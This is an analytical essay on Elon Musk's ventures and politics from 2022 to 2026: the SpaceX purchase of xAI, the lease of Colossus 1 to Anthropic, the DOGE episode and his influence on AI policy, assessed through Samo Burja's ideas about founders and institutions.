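SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. xAI had bought X in March 2025, so the deal also gave SpaceX a social network. Musk said the merger was meant to put data centers in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful. Burja takes this idea seriously. He argued that if AI really needs several more orders of magnitude of computing power, builders may have to escape the political and regulatory limits on Earth, and he noted that Google and Nvidia had shown interest too. He also called the combination of rockets and AI "a convenient narrative for their IPO".

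Three months later, on May 6, Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, the original Memphis site, according to Wikipedia's *Colossus (supercomputer)*. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" less than three months before the deal, as Krietzberg (2026) recalled in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*. An early estimate in Miller (2026), *SpaceXAI Leases Colossus 1 Supercomputer to Anthropic at $5 Billion Annually*, put the deal at $5 billion a year for four years, with more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power. At that price, Anthropic would pay about $2.60 per chip per hour, an ordinary rental rate for such chips. The annual total would be fifty times what xAI was earning at the end of 2024.

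xAI disrupted some of Grok's customers when it announced that it would retire eight models on May 15. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a developer who had just paid to move a project to one of those models and had less than two weeks to move it off. The developer vowed never to depend on an xAI product again. Willison wondered whether xAI had been running the retired models on Colossus 1.

Musk was still pursuing AI, however. The chips he leased out were under 30 percent of xAI's total, and many were older types. He said the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, a newer site nearby. Grok 4.7 followed in September, according to the jobs site Simplify. In November, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) used Colossus 2 as its example of the world's largest data center.

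### A change of course or a limit to his skill

Burja's remarks on xAI are brief, and in the June 2026 interview he did not discuss Grok's quality or the departing co-founders. What he said supports the idea of a live player changing course. He argued that selling models is a hard business because cheap or free models come close to the best ones and companies distill one another's work. He suggested that SpaceX may be "smarter" because it controls the data centers and can rent them to whichever company is ahead. If Anthropic left, SpaceX could build for Google.

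SpaceX set a good precedent for selling to rivals when it launched satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, which compete with its own Starlink internet service. The fees helped pay for its rockets. Musk has also recovered from bad plans before, as when he gave up on the over-automated Model 3 line. If AI does need a hundred times more computing power, whoever can build data centers fastest will have something that everyone else wants.

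The comparison with Starlink also shows where xAI fell short. SpaceX can launch its rivals' satellites without much risk because Starlink is far ahead of them, but with the lease it rented computing power to a rival whose models were better than its own. It's also hard to believe that Musk planned this from the start. He set out in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, was still insulting Anthropic in February 2026, and reportedly said that xAI needed rebuilding. The lease looks like a sensible use of capacity that a more successful laboratory would probably have wanted for itself.

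xAI's record is awkward for the hardware argument too. Google supports it, with its own chips, huge stores of data and some of the best models. Anthropic does not. It had no social network and it rented most of its computing power, yet it overtook xAI, which had both a social network and data centers of its own. Burja could answer that Anthropic's position is precarious, because Nvidia and the owners of its data centers have power over it. That may matter a great deal in a shortage, but it concedes that hardware alone did not produce the better model.

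Control did not close xAI's gap with OpenAI and Anthropic either. Musk had the control at xAI that his partners had refused him at OpenAI, along with more money than almost any founder in history. OpenAI's board, meanwhile, had fired its chief executive, and Anthropic's founders shared the leadership. OpenAI's head start of more than seven years explains some of the gap, but Anthropic was only two years older than xAI.

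The evidence therefore points to a limit on Musk's skill, though not one that covers all of AI. He was as good at building data centers as he had been at building rockets, and he quickly assembled a strong research team. He was much worse at keeping that team and at turning the largest supply of chips into the best model. Engineers can usually find the part that failed in a rocket, but a training run can disappoint for many reasons, and the researchers best able to identify the cause have offers from competitors.

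The lease's success as a pivot, in Burja's sense, depends on the rental business, which could thrive even if Grok never catches up. The risk is that chips age quickly. Colossus 1 opened in 2024 with a chip that Nvidia had introduced in 2022. By the end of a four-year lease, the original chips will be about six years old and their design about eight. To keep a tenant after that, SpaceX will have to continue buying new chips, for now mostly from Nvidia.

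## Musk in politics and AI policy, 2022 to 2026

Musk moved from business into politics through Twitter, the social network he later renamed X. He agreed to buy it for $44 billion in April 2022, tried to back out, and completed the purchase in October after the company sued him. Twitter was sixteen years old and had established ways of working. Within six months Musk had cut its staff from nearly 8,000 people to about 1,500.

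Burja (2020) wrote in *Reform Is Driven by Rising Elites* that founding an institution is very hard, founding a functional one is much harder, and refounding a dysfunctional one is "perhaps the hardest of all". If one accepts Musk's view that Twitter was dysfunctional, it was his first large attempt at refounding.

The site kept running, which many engineers had doubted it would, but the business shrank. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. When xAI bought X in March 2025, the deal valued it at $33 billion after debts, though Musk controlled both companies and set the price himself. The purchase worked much better as a source of political influence. Ibled describes how Musk used X to promote right-wing and libertarian candidates in Argentina, El Salvador, Germany, Britain and the United States. He endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024 and interviewed him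 on X the next month, telling him, "I've not been very political before." PBS's *How Elon Musk uses his X social media platform* reports that the broadcast began some 42 minutes late because of technical faults.

Owning X gave Musk a platform that no political party could take away, though a government could still block it. A Brazilian judge blocked X at the end of August 2024, when it was refusing to remove accounts and had no legal representative in the country. X complied and paid its fines, and Brazilians regained access in October. Starlink gave Musk more leverage because Ukraine's army depended on it. By September 2023, State Department officials were among those asking how much influence he had, according to Boise State Public Radio's *The future of Elon Musk* (2023).

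### Four episodes of Live Players

Burja and his co-host, Erik Torenberg, released "Advice for Trump and Elon" on November 8, 2024, three days after Trump won the presidential election. According to openpodme's show notes, they discussed the victory as the sign of a new alliance between right-wing politics and technology leaders such as Musk, and considered how technological innovation might help reform government institutions. Upstream, a sister podcast, released the same conversation a day later as *How Trump and Elon Could Rebuild the US Government* (2024). Trump announced the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on November 12, so the episode's advice came before Musk had done anything in office.

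The next episode, a week later, covered populism and the "deep state", using Trump, Brexit and Viktor Orbán's Hungary as examples. The fullest notes on this subject accompany Turpentine's *Trump & The Game of Populism w/ Samo Burja*. According to these notes, populists win elections but then struggle to govern against entrenched bureaucracies. Trump also faced resistance inside his own party, but Musk and X gave him stronger tools than he had in 2016. The notes attribute one piece of practical advice to Burja by name, that technology elites could pool their money to counter the Republican Party's traditional donors. Musk had already spent heavily on his own, with donations to Trump and other Republican candidates that Ibled puts at $277 million.

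Burja and Torenberg discussed Twitter in an episode that was out by December 22, 2024, when another podcast rebroadcast it as Moment of Zen's *Samo Burja on Elon Musk, X and Political Influence* (2024). According to the episode notes, social media platforms are places where elites talk to one another, and the future of politics may depend on personal branding and media personalities. In the openpodme version of the notes, Musk's purchase of Twitter "highlights the power of individual influence". That is true but incomplete, because the $44 billion purchase shows the power of money just as well.

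The fourth episode, from early 2025, was about Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants a chief executive with nearly absolute power to run the American state like a company. Years before DOGE, Yarvin had proposed retiring all government employees. The notes on openpodme mention his influence on ideas about government efficiency. They also repeat a claim from Burja's manuscript that natural selection does not keep companies functional and that institutions need leadership to adapt.

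According to those notes, gridlock stifles innovation and democracy may not work well in a gridlocked system, which sounds like a case for a strong executive. Yet their prime example of disastrous governance is China's one-child policy, which had nothing to do with gridlock. A small leadership imposed it on a vast country and kept it for more than three decades. If natural selection doesn't weed out bad designs, it doesn't weed out bad leaders either, and a state needs some other way to remove them, such as elections. The notes summarize a conversation between two people, so it would be unfair to hold Burja to every line, but the difficulty remains for anyone who wants to run a government like a founder's company.

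### Who reforms an institution

In the 2020 essay, which is also a chapter of the manuscript, Burja uses "elites" as the early sociologists Max Weber and Vilfredo Pareto did, to mean the people with predominant influence on society. Only they have the resources and independence to found institutions or refound old ones. Their power comes from formal positions, connections, or talent at persuasion, organizing or strategy, and usually from a mixture of these.

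Pareto thought a working elite must keep admitting capable newcomers, and most of the essay is about how they get in. A newcomer has to be useful to people who already hold power. Michael Bloomberg sold financial data that others lacked. Robert Clive, a clerk in the East India Company, proved to be a gifted soldier and ended up governing Bengal. Martin Luther King Jr. could make agreements on behalf of people the existing elite could not reach. Newcomers must also show loyalty, since they will learn things that could harm their patrons. Once inside, they can point out flaws in an institution or suggest improvements its leaders have missed.

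The essay covers how people rise in much more depth than how they reform anything afterward. King is the one clear case of a newcomer changing a system, and he had a mass movement behind him. Clive is a worrying example, because his success enriched the Company's officers, and within a few years a catastrophic famine struck Bengal.

Musk was the world's richest man in 2024 but a newcomer to government, and he entered it much as Burja describes, with money, a media platform and a reputation for cutting costs, all of which Trump could use. Burja's essay includes a model for the role in Edwin Stanton, Abraham Lincoln's secretary of war. Stanton was rude and hot-tempered, and the public trusted him partly for that reason, which let him play "bad cop" to Lincoln's "good cop". But Musk's position was much less secure than that of Stanton, who ran a department with a legal office and many clerks.

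### What DOGE did

Trump named Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy to head DOGE and asked them to cut regulations, dismiss unneeded workers and save money. Fortune's *Elon Musk wants to gut the government like he did at Twitter* (2024) reported that they expected "mass head-count reductions" to be their main tool and that Ramaswamy had suggested firing 75 percent of federal employees. During the campaign, Musk had spoken of saving at least $2 trillion.

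Staff cuts could not have reached the $2 trillion target, which was around 30 percent of the roughly $6.8 trillion the federal government spent in fiscal year 2024. Pay and benefits for civilian employees cost roughly $300 billion a year. Firing three-quarters of them would have saved about $225 billion, or 11 percent of the target, even if none were replaced. Most of the rest of the budget goes to pensions, health care, defense and interest, which only Congress can change substantially. At Twitter, staff had been one of the biggest costs, and Musk could cut it without a vote.

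Ramaswamy left DOGE on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025. DOGE took over the United States Digital Service, a small group of technologists that had been repairing government software since 2014. Some of its employees resigned in protest, according to *Response to the Department of Government Efficiency*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. By Burja's standards this was a strange start, since a team that could already fix federal software was close to what a reformer would want to build.

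Musk's own authority was unclear. The White House told a court in February that he was a senior adviser who could not make government decisions himself. But Trump described him as "in charge", and a court called him DOGE's leader, according to PrivacyTools' *Network of the Department of Government Efficiency*. Burja's essay distinguishes formal reality from actual reality, using Alan Greenspan's deliberately obscure press conferences as the example, and the distinction fits Musk well. His actual power had little legal basis, so it lasted only as long as Trump supported him. At a cabinet meeting on March 6, Trump told the department heads that they, not Musk, would decide on staff cuts.

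DOGE moved fast in its first weeks and damaged things it did not understand. In February the government dismissed hundreds of people at the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer used an AI model to find contracts to cancel. ProPublica found that the program read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and valued some at $34 million when they were worth about $35,000. Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding?* (2025) concluded that officials had made cuts without understanding the government's mission. Burja's idea of a tradition of knowledge explains why this is dangerous, because a list of salaries does not distinguish staff who know which rules matter from staff who don't.

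Musk left at the end of May 2025, as his 130 days as a special government employee ran out. DOGE's website eventually claimed savings of $214 billion, about a tenth of the original promise. Reporters who checked the entries found many that were inflated or wrong. In August, Politico could confirm only about $1.4 billion of the $32.7 billion in contract savings it examined. Federal spending rose about 4 percent in fiscal year 2025, to $7 trillion.

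Democrats on a Senate subcommittee estimated in July that DOGE had wasted $21 billion, a figure Big Think repeated in a critical commentary. Most of that was pay for employees who had agreed to resign and were on leave until the autumn. "Wasted" is too strong a word for much of this one-time cost, because the government will recover it by paying fewer salaries if their jobs stay empty. Federal employment fell by about 270,000, or 9 percent, between January and November 2025, an unusually large drop for peacetime. DOGE made the government smaller but not cheaper, and there is little evidence that it made any agency work better, which is what refounding would mean.

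The courts did less to stop DOGE than the early rulings suggested. In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland found that Musk had probably violated the Constitution in helping to close the foreign aid agency USAID, because he was using the powers of an officer without Senate confirmation. An appeals court suspended the order ten days later. The Supreme Court let DOGE see Social Security records in June, and in July it let the administration plan mass layoffs, without deciding whether particular layoffs were legal. In September a judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully directed the firing of thousands of probationary workers, but he did not order their reinstatement, partly because so many had moved on. Brookings had warned that DOGE's changes might not last because their legal basis was dubious, but DOGE often moved so fast that the changes were permanent before a court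 could rule on them.

Burja's distinction between owned and borrowed power predicts Musk's fall better than his behavior in office. People with borrowed power should be cautious, but Musk was reckless. He could take risks because he had rockets and a fortune to go back to. When he and Trump quarreled in public in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's companies' contracts. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them vital to NASA and the Defense Department. Trump could quickly remove Musk from his post, but no other rocket company had the capacity to replace SpaceX.

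DOGE faded quickly, and in November 2025 the head of the federal personnel office said it no longer existed as a centralized body. The following month, Musk called it "somewhat successful" but said he would not do it again and would have worked on his companies instead. In January 2026 he was again giving millions to a Republican candidate. The notes to the Yarvin episode contain no verdict on DOGE, which was only starting work when the episode appeared.

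### Musk's influence on AI policy

Musk had been warning about AI for a decade before he had an office in Washington. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, calling for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered xAI earlier that month. A pause would have given his new company time to catch up with the leaders, so it is easy to suspect his motives for signing. That September, Senate leaders invited him and other executives to a closed meeting on AI, and he told reporters afterward that the industry needed a referee.

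His support for SB 1047 is harder to explain as self-interest, because the California bill would have covered xAI as well. It would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and to keep the ability to shut those models down. OpenAI opposed it. Musk wrote in August 2024 that it was "a tough call" but that the state should probably pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so neither of Musk's two best-known interventions changed what developers had to do.

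Musk's support for regulation had limits. In July 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and complained that other parts would harm innovation. At the end of 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data.

Musk had remarkable access to Trump in early 2025. In a joint television interview with the president that February, transcribed by The American Presidency Project, he argued that if officials can block what voters want, "what we live in is a bureaucracy and not a democracy". The dates don't offer much support for crediting him with the administration's AI policy. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, but the Republican platform had promised this in July 2024, days before Musk endorsed Trump.

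Musk lost on the matter he cared about most, his rivalry with Sam Altman. The day after the inauguration, Trump and Altman announced Stargate at the White House, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. Musk posted that the companies didn't have the money. In May, according to The Wall Street Journal, he tried to hold up a deal for an OpenAI data center in Abu Dhabi unless it included xAI, but the White House went ahead anyway. Having a product to sell seems to have helped him more than access to Trump did. In July, after he had left government and fallen out with Trump, the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

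The notes to Burja's political episodes don't mention the pause letter or SB 1047. His theory suggests that Musk's data centers and satellites will give him more lasting influence over AI policy than any appointment. Events so far fit this inference, but Burja is not on record as predicting it.

### The founder as ruler

Ibled objects to how Musk and Thiel talk about founders. Ibled argues that they present the founder as the enlightened future leader of "a redeemed social order", whose success in business supposedly proves he is fit to rule after democracy. Thiel writes that new technologies are like miracles and that founders uncover the world's remaining secrets. The word "founder" also gains prestige from its association with the founding fathers of the United States.

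The other half of the argument is that this godlike figure is always under threat. Ibled borrows the title of one of Thiel's Stanford classes, "Founder as Victim, Founder as God", and uses ideas from Freud and Lacan to argue that the two roles depend on each other. Musk described the inventor as both magician and martyr in a 2012 speech, when he compared new technology to magic that could have had its maker burned at the stake three hundred years ago.

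Ibled's reading is persuasive about the stories Musk and Thiel promote, but less so about the men themselves. It relies on speeches, books, interviews and posts, which are carefully managed, and Ibled concedes that it is difficult to know whether the two believe these stories. A psychoanalytic reading can also find hidden anxiety in almost any boast. Some of the hostility is also real, since most polls found opposition to Musk and DOGE even though a majority liked the idea of an efficiency agency, according to the article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

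Part of the criticism does apply to Burja. He too places the American founders in the same class as other builders of institutions, and he argued in a 2020 essay that founding important functional institutions "tends to rightfully make elites of those who found them". The word "rightfully" adds the claim that these people deserve the power they gain, but he gives no argument for this in the essay. A person may build an excellent rocket company and have no better claim than anyone else to decide who receives foreign aid.

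The rest of the criticism does not fit Burja well. He counts the Russian government as a live player, so the term is hardly praise, and he writes that it would be wrong to excuse elites from responsibility while institutions are failing. He describes founders as mortal people who face a succession problem and have to show that what they built works. The Turpentine notes call for a new balance between populist movements and administrative institutions in Western democracies, which is far from replacing democracy with a chief executive. Ibled's charge is stronger against Burja's advice. When he suggests that technology elites pool their money to outweigh other Republican donors, he goes beyond describing their power, and he does not say what voters would get in return.
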